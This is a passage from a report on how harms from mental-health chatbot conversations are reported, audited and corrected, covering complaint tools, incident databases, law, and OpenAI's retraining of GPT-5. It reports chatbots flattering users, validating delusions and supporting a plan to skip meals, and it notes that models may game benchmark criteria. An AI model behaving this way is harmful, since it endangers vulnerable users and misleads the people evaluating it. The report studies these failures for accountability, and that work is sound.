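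CCDH also could not see what happened inside the company. Staff may have read all 20 reports and passed them to engineers without writing back. To find out, the researchers would have had to repeat the conversations some weeks later and compare the replies, which would also have tested the last step of the correction loop. CCDH campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies and decided for itself which replies were harmful. The European Commission was considering stricter supervision of ChatGPT at the time, according to *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025).

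### Feedback tools in 32 products

Many people may never reach a complaint form. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback about the AI. The 32 that did included general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, and AI features in shops, search engines and social media.

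When a product offered a list of problems to choose from, the list always covered performance, such as whether a reply was relevant or accurate. Only some lists mentioned harm, bias or offensive content, and users sometimes had to open another menu to find those options. Other products had a separate "Report" option. Most products gave no indication of what would happen to the feedback or who would see it, and some did not confirm that it had arrived.

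The researchers also built their own feedback tool and watched 13 people use it. Each person imagined a problem with an AI feature and tried to report it. Those with a serious problem often skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which they saw as a way to vote, and looked for a report link or customer support instead. Some wanted to complain to the chatbot directly. People also took the word "unsafe" to mean physical danger, so someone whose chatbot had encouraged a delusion might not choose it.

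Frik and colleagues worked with the shopping site eBay, where two of them were employed. Six of the 32 products were eBay features, all 13 testers were eBay users, none of them in distress, and the imagined problems were about shopping. The study covered only free products in English and did not count how many products lacked a category for harm, so it identifies recurring design faults but does not measure how widespread they are. But the products came mostly from large companies with plenty of designers and lawyers, and smaller companion apps may well do worse.

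These faults date back to at least 2023. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May of that year and examined the feedback buttons then in use. They concluded that the design encouraged quick, individual comments about performance and discouraged users from discussing problems with one another. Patients of the same therapist also seldom discuss their treatment with one another, but a licensing board can compare their complaints.

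### Complaints about companion chatbots

In November 2025, Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 adults who had used AI companions for four months to five years (*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, 2026). Some used companion chatbots such as Replika, Nomi.AI and Kindroid, and others had formed a relationship with ChatGPT or another general-purpose chatbot. The harms they described included unsolicited sexual or violent messages and the sudden loss of a companion after an update.

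A few users had complained, only to be brushed off, blamed or ignored. One complained to Replika about sexual messages and received what they called a "wall of legalese" from a moderator, who suggested that the user had probably tried to get around the chatbot's restrictions. Another said that a lead developer on a companion forum told people they must have prompted the behaviour themselves, deleted critical posts and blocked users who asked questions in good faith. If that account is right, the company was also removing evidence that would have shown users that others had the same problem.

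Not everyone wanted stricter safeguards. One participant had filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT changed its tone when they expressed strong feelings, which felt like a punishment. OpenAI had not answered after more than a month. Because complaints can conflict, a company would need some standard of good care to decide which ones to act on.

The participants were unusually committed and articulate users from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions. Eom and colleagues accepted their accounts without checking them and did not interview the companies. The twenty interviews show how a complaint can fail even when the user recognises the harm and knows where to report it, because the company can blame the user for the conversation. They cannot show how often companies dismiss complaints.

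### Incident databases and company responses

Three public collections gather reports about many companies. The AI Incident Database gives each incident a standard identifier, as registers of software flaws do. The AIAAIC Repository records incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which collects reports of incidents from news worldwide almost as they happen.

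All three databases depend largely on journalists. A death that leads to a lawsuit is likely to be included, but a case where someone quietly stops taking a medicine after talking to a chatbot probably won't be. The databases also have no power to obtain conversations or order a correction.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used the collections to study what happened after incidents of all kinds, including many unrelated to chatbots. They took 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, and had a language model extract any responses the article mentioned. The model found responses in 6,902 entries and sorted those from 6,893 of them into 32 types, with up to five types per entry. The ranges below give the lowest and highest figures across the three databases.

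| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Lawsuit, or action by a court, the police or a regulator | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Disabling, limiting or withdrawing the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, or restrictions on sale | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training or support for staff, users or victims | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

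Companies probably fix more systems than these figures suggest. Engineers can retrain a model without telling anyone, whereas lawsuits and fines attract reporters. The figures probably understate denial and avoidance too, because journalists rarely write about a company that ignores a complaint.

The extraction also contains some errors. Another language model compared 375 of the extracted statements with the original articles and judged 86.7 percent to be faithful. Most of the unfaithful ones left out a qualification or the name of the person making the claim. More importantly, Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether companies had carried out the reported responses or whether the responses had reduced harm.

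The AI Incident Database describes what two companies announced after teenagers' suicides, but the entries do not record whether either company's chatbot later gave better replies to a suicidal teenager. In one case, the parents of a 16-year-old who died sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and at times discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI said it was working on easier access to emergency services, ways to connect users with people they trust, and stronger protections for teenagers. When Character.AI faced a lawsuit over another teenager's suicide, it announced that it had recruited people to lead its work on safety and content rules, as well as more safety engineers.

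In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and restored the service that spring, while the authority continued its investigation. The authority could insist on changes because it had a legal standard to apply and could keep the service closed until OpenAI acted.

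### The 185 accounts of delusion and harm

Support groups can hear from people whose experiences never reach the news. The Human Line Project, a group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them, collected accounts through its website from August 2025 to February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed these accounts after the group removed identifying details.

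The researchers discarded duplicates, empty responses and accounts with too little detail, which left 185 of the original 237. Affected people wrote 95 of these, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. Two raters with clinical experience read each account and recorded symptoms, the chatbot's behaviour and what happened afterwards. A third rater settled disagreements.

Of the 185 accounts, 102 clearly described delusional beliefs, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious, and some people believed they had a religious mission or had made a great scientific discovery. Across all the accounts, 57 percent mentioned social isolation, 33 percent the breakdown of a relationship and 17 percent the loss of a job. Four accounts described a death by suicide. About a third of the people affected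 had a previous psychiatric diagnosis, so chatbots may also harm people who were not already ill, and they may not have caused every illness in the sample.

Relatives and friends were much more likely than the affected people to report isolation and loss of insight, meaning the person could no longer recognise that something was wrong. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in a delusional episode may be less able to notice or report it, though relatives may also have written about the more severe cases. Either way, a complaint button inside the chatbot is a poor way to detect this kind of harm, because the person who can see the problem may be a parent or partner who has no account and has never read the conversation.

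In most of the 86 accounts that included a month, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update and extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations. These changes may have contributed to the harm, but more people were also using chatbots by then.

The study has other limitations. The raters agreed only moderately on who had delusions, because many accounts were short. The form for relatives included direct questions about isolation and about whether the person thought the AI was alive, which may have raised those counts. Nobody checked medical records. Two of the researchers had received funding from OpenAI for other work, and one ran the support group.

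### The missing denominator

Everyone who wrote to the Human Line Project had already concluded that a chatbot had done harm. The 55 percent figure for delusions therefore describes a self-selected group of people who sought out the project's form, and it cannot be used to estimate what proportion of chatbot users become delusional.

To calculate a rate of harm, researchers need to know how many people were harmed and how many were exposed to the risk. ChatGPT featured in 126 of the 185 accounts and had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026. That is about one case per seven million users, but it is not a meaningful rate because nobody knows what share of affected people filled in the form. The 126 accounts would represent 1,260 cases if one in ten did, or 1.26 million if one in ten thousand did. Some of the people in the accounts might have become ill even without a chatbot.

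Drug regulators face the same difficulty. Doctors and patients can choose whether to report suspected side effects, and many never do. Some reported symptoms have nothing to do with the drug. Regulators therefore use the reports to detect possible problems and rely on studies to measure the risk.

One common technique compares how often a suspected side effect appears in reports about one drug and in reports about other drugs, so it doesn't require knowing how many people took the drug. Suppose a database holds 200 reports about a new drug, and 20 of them, or 10 percent, mention liver damage. Among 10,000 reports about other drugs, 200 mention it, or 2 percent. Liver damage is five times as common in the reports about the new drug, so someone should investigate. The ratio can mislead, for instance if news coverage has prompted people to report liver damage.

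Something similar could work for chatbots if reports about many products went into one database, each with the model version and date. A sudden rise in reports of delusions after an update would then stand out from the reports about other models. The Human Line Project has too few accounts for this, and more than half of them lack a usable date.

The bigger difference is that drug companies must report some complaints to regulators. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days. A patient who phones the company can therefore prompt a report to the agency without knowing it exists. Makers of medical devices have similar duties, but most of the chatbots that people ask for health advice are not sold as devices. As far as the CCDH researchers could tell, the company that received their 20 reports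 did not have to pass any of them on.

### Duties under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services that store users' content to let people report illegal material. The service must acknowledge each report and tell the sender what it decided. OpenAI's page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* directs European users to a form for such reports. For other questions, they can telephone or use an AI chat interface on the company's help site.

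The Act is poorly suited to harmful advice. A dangerous diet plan is not necessarily illegal, and the rules on stored content were written for material that users supply, so it is uncertain how far they cover ChatGPT's replies. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, reviewers close a report without further action if the content breaks neither the law nor OpenAI's terms. Users can challenge certain moderation decisions, but the challenge concerns how OpenAI handled the content, and a clinician need not review the advice. In 2025, national authorities sent OpenAI no orders under the Act to remove illegal content.

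OpenAI will soon face stricter duties in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI counted about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the six months to the end of September. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), the company has until January 2027 to comply. It will have to assess and reduce the wider risks its service creates, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

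These duties could matter more for health advice than the complaint form, because they apply even if no user reports a particular reply. The risks that OpenAI must consider include harm to public health, children and mental well-being. But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations about health or personal distress involve no web search. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service".

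Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function may still fall within the risk assessment, because the Act covers systems related to the designated service. They also note a less encouraging precedent, the Commission's designation of Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages. How much of ChatGPT the new duties cover will depend on how the Commission supervises OpenAI from 2027.

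The EU's AI Act comes closer to drug-safety reporting. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must monitor them after release and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to national authorities. They usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, or 10 days after learning of a death. High-risk systems include AI used to prioritise emergency patients and some medical devices. An ordinary general-purpose or companion chatbot is usually not classed as high-risk, even if many of its users treat it as a therapist. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until 2028.

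Under a separate rule, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The duty can apply to the companies behind the leading general-purpose chatbots, but it may not cover a companion app that runs on a smaller model. If the app runs on a large model, the duty belongs to the model's maker, which may never hear about the incident.

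Eom and colleagues object more broadly that the Act was designed mainly for AI that performs particular tasks, whereas the harms of AI companionship can build up over weeks or months. A company may be able to identify one reply that preceded a suicide attempt, but it is much harder to say when a growing dependence on a chatbot became a serious incident.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that offer companion chatbots in the state. According to National Law Review's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* (2025), each company must maintain a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, refer users to crisis services when needed, and publish details of the protocol on its website. New York has had a similar law since November 2025. California's law also lets people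 sue if a violation injures them.

From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing harmful replies about suicide, and say how many crisis referrals the chatbot issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from the reports, so outsiders will have regular company figures, which news databases and support groups cannot provide.

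The figures will be hard to interpret. If a company reports 50,000 referrals one year and 80,000 the next, more users may have been in crisis, the chatbot may have gained users, or engineers may have made its filter more sensitive. Companies do not have to include in their reports the number of complaints they received or the number of suicidal messages their chatbots missed. The figures also count every referral equally, whether it got the user help or the user found it useless.

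## Clinician review and retraining by developers

Clinicians can recognise bad advice that users mistake for good care, and developers can use clinicians' judgments to retrain a chatbot. OpenAI did this in 2025 with the help of more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. It had withdrawn a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that spring, and by the autumn it faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. On 3 October it updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, after training the new version to respond better to people in distress.

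OpenAI published its method and results later that month, so outsiders can follow the attempt from defining the problem to checking live conversations. Clinicians contributed to much of the work, but OpenAI ran every stage.

### How clinicians help retrain a model

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process. Staff define a type of harm, start measuring it, and ask outside experts to check the definitions. Staff then change the model or product and measure again to see whether the change worked.

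OpenAI relies heavily on written guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of a particular problem and what good and bad replies look like. In one published example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are hovering over their house and stealing their thoughts. Going along with the belief would be a bad reply, so ChatGPT takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can steal thoughts. It suggests a breathing exercise, and then contacting a doctor, a friend or the US crisis line.

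Each clinician did one or more of four jobs. They wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, analysed the model's replies, rated the safety of replies from different models, or gave general advice. OpenAI does not explain exactly how it used this work in training. Developers commonly train a model to imitate ideal replies, and use expert ratings to build or check a reward signal. A reward signal based on clinicians' ratings has an advantage over one based on users' thumbs-up ratings, because clinicians should give a low score to a reply that flatters a user into stopping their medication.

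Clinicians can read very few of a chatbot's replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed about 1,800 for this update, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI therefore uses language models to grade many more replies against its written standards. This applies the experts' judgment more widely, but it also applies any mistakes in the standards just as widely.

OpenAI also expanded access to crisis lines, added reminders to take breaks in long sessions, and redirected some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

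### The people affected

The update focused on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15 percent showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fell into more than one group.

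The Decoder calculates in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that, with 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in 2026, so if the shares have stayed the same, the numbers are now above 700,000 and 1.5 million.

Such estimates are unreliable because the conversations are so rare. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other people will flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. A slightly stricter or looser detector would give a noticeably different count. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improved.

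### What the test scores compare

OpenAI tested the old and new versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The pass rates it reported appear to show a dramatic improvement, particularly for psychosis and mania, but the failure rate is more useful for judging safety.

| Area | Pass rate, old → new GPT-5 | Failure rate, old → new | Fall in test failures | Estimated fall in live failures |
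|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% → 92% | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The new model still failed about one in eleven hard cases involving suicide and self-harm, a pass rate of 91 percent. The old version had failed nearly one in four.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to its safety report on the model, confirms that the comparison is between the versions of 15 August and 3 October. It also says that language models graded the replies and passed any that contained nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. A reply that passed could still be poor care.

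The supplement gives almost the same scores for mental health and emotional reliance, but different ones for self-harm. The pass rate rose from 87.4 to 93.3 percent on its test for users who express an intention to harm themselves, and from 80.5 to 89 percent on its test for requests for self-harm instructions. Failures therefore fell by 47 and 44 percent, less than the 61 percent in the table. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but the two documents presumably used different sets of conversations.

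The choice of test cases also favoured the new version. OpenAI built the tests around situations its existing models handled badly, which is sensible for finding faults but skews a comparison between models. If two equally good models each fail 10 percent of conversations, independently of each other, a test made entirely from the first model's failures would give the first model zero and the second 90 percent. OpenAI's selection was not that extreme, and the new version probably was much better, but the jump from 27 to 92 percent overstates the change in everyday use.

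The live estimates avoid some of this bias because they come from real conversations, but OpenAI reported only how far the failure rate fell, not what it was to begin with. A 65 percent fall could mean a drop from 20 percent to 7 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. If 1.2 million people with suicidal plans each received one relevant reply a week, 84,000 of those replies would be bad in the first case and 8,400 in the second. The estimates also miss failures in conversations that OpenAI's detector did not pick up. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI linked the fall to its additional safeguards as well as the new model, so retraining may explain only part of it.

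Retraining can also cause unintended changes in behaviour. On a test of short factual questions, the new version's accuracy fell from 46 to 44 percent, and the rate of invented answers rose from 49 to 52 percent. The differences are small, and most of the safety scores in the supplement improved. Still, a developer who corrects one kind of advice needs to test the other kinds again.

### What the clinicians concluded

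Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared the new model with GPT-4o. They found that it gave 39 percent fewer undesirable replies in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, 52 percent fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42 percent fewer in those about emotional reliance. These results are better evidence than the automated scores in one respect, because trained people judged the replies. But the clinicians' published results do not cover the August version of GPT-5, so readers cannot use them to confirm how much the October update improved the model.

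The clinicians' ratings also show a smaller improvement. In the mental health conversations, the new model gave 61 undesirable replies for every 100 from GPT-4o. If clinicians had faulted only 8 percent of the new model's replies, as the automated grader did, they would have faulted about 13 percent of GPT-4o's. That would be surprisingly low, given that the August GPT-5 failed 73 percent of the automated test. The two sets of conversations may have differed in difficulty, or the clinicians may have been stricter than the automated grader.

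Other research gives some reason to doubt the automated graders. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four language models with human experts, using 70,000 ratings of mental health replies, and found that the models consistently gave higher scores. The models were reliable judges of whether a reply was informative or offered guidance, but less reliable on safety. These findings don't prove that OpenAI's grader was too generous, since OpenAI designed it for a narrower task, but they are a reason to keep clinicians checking the results.

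Clinicians judging whether a reply was desirable agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, since two people tossing coins would agree on half the replies. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, accounts for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. If chance agreement was 50 percent, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If the clinicians each approved of 70 percent of replies, chance agreement would be 58 percent and kappa would be between 0.31 and 0.45.

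Some disagreement among clinicians is normal in mental health care. One psychologist may want a chatbot to mention a crisis line at the first hint of despair, while another may worry that this will end the conversation. A developer still has to train the model to follow one approach, and OpenAI does not say how it chose when its experts were split. A high pass rate therefore shows that the replies followed OpenAI's standard, though many clinicians might have preferred a different one.

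### MentalHealthBench

The October tests were mainly for OpenAI's own use. In September 2026 the company released a public benchmark, which it describes in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method, used for comparing models on the same task. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop MentalHealthBench.

OpenAI made it because most mental health tests concentrate on emergencies. People also ask chatbots how to cope with stress, deal with a difficult relationship or support a relative. Advice on these subjects can do harm even when nobody mentions suicide, for example if a chatbot persuades someone that their partner's controlling behaviour is normal.

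DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, reports that OpenAI's MentalHealthBench contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages. The conversations range from everyday problems to emergencies, and the users include teenagers, adults and carers. Experts from 22 countries wrote 5,262 criteria for scoring the replies, an average of just over four per conversation.

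Some criteria are worth more points than others. Suppose a mother asks how to talk to her son, who has stopped going to school. An expert might give 5 points for asking whether he has mentioned harming himself, 3 for suggesting a calm way to start the conversation, and 2 for explaining how to contact the school. A reply that does only the last two earns 5 points out of 10, however warm and fluent it is. Criteria written for each conversation can reward details that a general rule about safe replies would not cover.

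The method resembles OpenAI's earlier HealthBench, which covers health in general. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians helped create HealthBench, which contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all used HealthBench in their reports on new models.

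For *HealthBench-Psych*, clinicians outside OpenAI picked out the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health. The researchers tested 20 models on them and had three language models from different companies grade the replies. The leading models were statistically tied, so a buyer or regulator could not use the result to identify the safest. Because OpenAI had published HealthBench, outsiders could check its material, choose their own graders and test its competitors.

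OpenAI now regularly includes such tests in its safety reports. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for two models it updated in October, has sections on HealthBench, MentalHealthBench and conversations with simulated users designed to provoke mental health failures. In its August 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it ran its safety tests on the lowest reasoning setting, where the model reasons least before answering, because most people use it that way. That makes the scores more relevant to ordinary users than scores from the highest setting would be.

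A company can also get its own measurements wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected the HealthBench figures it had published for GPT-6 Astra, because it had set up the test incorrectly. It deserves credit for disclosing the mistake, but an outsider reading the original figures would have had little chance of spotting it.

A developer's own benchmark can show that a new model does better than an old one on the same questions under the same conditions, but not that users are better off, because nobody in a synthetic conversation follows the advice and experiences the results. Scores also become less informative once a developer trains a model to meet the published criteria, since the model may learn to include the expected phrases without getting better at unfamiliar problems.

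Tests by others suggest that current models have improved most where the danger is obvious. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six major models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. *K-Bench* (2026), which had models talk to simulated patients for up to 20 turns, found that the models could do very well even when the risk emerged gradually. But research described in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) found that chatbots that recognise distress often fail to refer the user to help.

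### The trusted-contact feature

Someone who is suicidal may need more than a better reply, and a therapist might call a relative. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a 120-day plan that included connecting ChatGPT users with people they trust, according to *OpenAI’s mental health roadmap* from Becker's Behavioral Health. OpenAI also said it was setting up a council of experts in mental health and youth development to advise on safeguards, including parental controls. More than 90 physicians from 30 countries had already contributed to OpenAI's work.

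OpenAI added a Trusted Contact feature to ChatGPT in May 2026. Users can name someone in the app's settings, and ChatGPT alerts that person if it detects a serious safety risk. The feature works only for users who have set it up.

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) looked in September at how people learn about the feature. A producer who had never used ChatGPT opened an account on her phone, and the app did not mention the feature. When she asked about it, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after the reporter insisted that ChatGPT had it. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about the feature either.

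OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode, which the producer had been using. It also said ChatGPT may suggest the feature to people who type messages showing suicidal thoughts and serious distress. A few journalists cannot tell how many users know about the feature. The company said adoption had been good but gave no figures. It would also need to show how many alerts it sends, how many are false alarms, and whether the contacts respond.

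The experts who spoke to NPR saw some value in the idea. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be best to offer it to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. People in her organisation's peer support groups had said they would like to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

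Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful about people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Many believe they are a burden to others and may not want to name a contact. A trained clinician can talk this through with them and help them choose the right person, and she did not think a chatbot could replace that.

### Comparison with professional peer review

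OpenAI's process is much like peer review in a hospital. Clinicians examine individual cases without waiting for a complaint, and the aim is to improve future care rather than punish anyone. The developer has an advantage over the hospital because it can apply a lesson to every later conversation and then measure the result.

The reviewers have much less independence, however. OpenAI selects and pays them, and writes the definitions it asks them to check. The tasks it lists for its clinicians do not include approving or blocking a release. Its account describes nothing that would stop it from overruling a psychiatrist, as it overruled its own testers in April 2025.

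Internal review can have value even when the organisation chooses the reviewers and keeps many of their discussions private, as hospitals also do. But a licensing board can open its own investigation into a doctor the hospital has cleared. No equivalent board can take over the case when a clinician on a developer's panel believes that a chatbot is still dangerous.

The developer also decides what to publish. OpenAI disclosed more than it had to, including disagreement among its experts and some scores that got worse. Outsiders learn much less from an announcement of new safety staff, like the one Character.AI made after a teenager's suicide. But OpenAI left out live failure rates. Readers depend on the company for these, and a company has reasons to choose flattering figures.

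OpenAI also has commercial reasons to limit the corrections. The Decoder points to a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that described interactions with real people as competition for ChatGPT. A reply that encourages a lonely user to call a friend may be good care but reduce use of ChatGPT. OpenAI trained its model to give such replies in October, which suggests it was willing to accept some loss of usage. It is harder to know from outside whether it would accept a large one.

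Developers have a reasonable answer to these objections. Only they can retrain the model, and they can best see what people ask it. OpenAI estimated that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so finding 1,000 such messages would require searching about 10 million. Giving a licensing board or a university that many private messages would create serious risks. An outside reviewer who sees only invented conversations may also miss problems that real users run into every day.

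The argument about retraining is hard to dispute, but companies can share some information about how people use their chatbots. In August 2026 Transluce, a research group that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of 77 model versions from at least eight developers, using simulated users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support, to make the simulations more realistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the versions that outside testers normally use. More than 30 clinical experts from universities, professional bodies and a crisis service helped define and check the behaviours the evaluation measured.

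Transluce found improvement at OpenAI and at other companies. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 had reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 percent of its simulated conversations, compared with 2 to 36 percent for the newest models. This fits the idea that developers can correct such faults when they try, though it does not show how much clinicians contributed at each company. The newest models also varied widely, and the worst of them still reinforced delusions or mania in more than a third of conversations.

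## Independent tests and audits

A company that tests its own chatbot chooses the questions and decides which results to publish. In an audit, someone outside the company does both. Without waiting for a complaint, auditors can put the same problem to several chatbots, compare the replies, and ask again after an update. But most auditors have no authority over the companies they test. They can usually only publish what they find, whereas a licensing board can suspend a therapist who gives bad advice.

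### How an audit works

Auditors test chatbots with invented users because it would be unethical to send people in crisis to a chatbot that might harm them. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) created nine such users to test Replika in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. Language models drafted descriptions of people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder, and of an incel, a man who belongs to an online community hostile to women. A clinical psychologist picked the best drafts. Another language model then played each character and, as a check, filled in standard psychological questionnaires in character. All the characters scored in the severe or clinical range for their conditions.

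The characters began by chatting with Replika about ordinary things like family and work, because companion chatbots can respond differently to new and established accounts. They then raised risky subjects, such as skipping meals or drinking to cope with flashbacks, in conversations of up to 15 turns. A second program checked each message before it was sent, and sent it back for rewriting if it didn't fit the character or the subject.

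GPT-5 labelled each of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful or not, and called 15.2 percent of them harmful. The researchers labelled 250 of the replies themselves and found that GPT-5 was correct on 86.8 percent of those. If GPT-5 mislabelled 13.2 percent of all the replies, the true share of harmful ones could be anywhere from 2 percent, if every mistake was a false alarm, to 28 percent, if every mistake was a harmful reply that it missed.

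An auditor has to repeat the same conversations after an update to find out whether a company has corrected a fault, but few do this. Juneja and Lomidze tested Replika over a single period, so their results cannot show whether later versions were safer.

### Replika and Character.AI

Juneja and Lomidze also ran the same characters and scenarios on Character.AI, where GPT-5 labelled 35.7 percent of 1,586 replies harmful. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users receive harmful replies, because the researchers chose subjects likely to provoke them. The comparison between the two apps is more informative, although the harmful-or-not label does not distinguish minor lapses from dangerous ones.

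Replika did best where the danger was most obvious. It gave no harmful replies when a depressed character talked about actively wanting to die. When a character with an eating disorder wanted to make up for eating, 62.5 percent of the replies were harmful, and when a character with PTSD described using alcohol or drugs to cope, 56.2 percent were. Each rate is based on only a few dozen replies, but the differences are large.

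Most of the harm came from replies that sounded kind. About 91 percent of Replika's replies supported or echoed what the character said, and only 1.4 percent refused something or set a limit. When one character felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised to support her "in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what", a reply that a real user might well have given a thumbs-up.

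Juneja and Lomidze suggest that developers could use their harm labels as a training reward signal that penalises harmful replies. This could help, but the auditor would then need new scenarios, and preferably a different grader, to get an independent result.

### Testing the app instead of the model

Many audits do not test the product that people use. Developers can reach most large models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send messages to the model and receive its replies. The API may not include the standing instructions, filters and memory of an app such as ChatGPT. Researchers often prefer the API because a program can hold thousands of conversations through it cheaply, but the results may not apply to the app.

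Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They took 14 opening messages from an existing benchmark, covering conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, and pseudoscience, and used the language model Kimi K2 to simulate the user. They ran a 20-turn conversation from each opening with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the ChatGPT app and the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Student research assistants copied messages to and from the app by hand.

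Two assistants graded every reply. They looked for four helpful behaviours, such as disagreeing with a false claim or referring the user to help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They scored the strength of each from 1 to 3, and the researchers averaged the scores per turn. If a chatbot flattered the user mildly in ten of 20 replies and strongly in two, its sycophancy score would be (10 × 1 + 2 × 3) ÷ 20, or 0.8.

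In the app, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour. This result supports OpenAI's claim to have improved its models, and OpenAI did not select or pay the people who produced it. But GPT-5 still scored nearly 1 per turn for sycophancy, and it flattered the user more than it disagreed. A score of 1 could mean mild flattery in every reply or strong flattery in a third of them.

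Through the API, GPT-4o's harmful behaviour score was nearly twice as high as in the app, and it referred users to help about one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two and did slightly worse in the app. Researchers therefore cannot correct an API result by assuming that the app is always safer.

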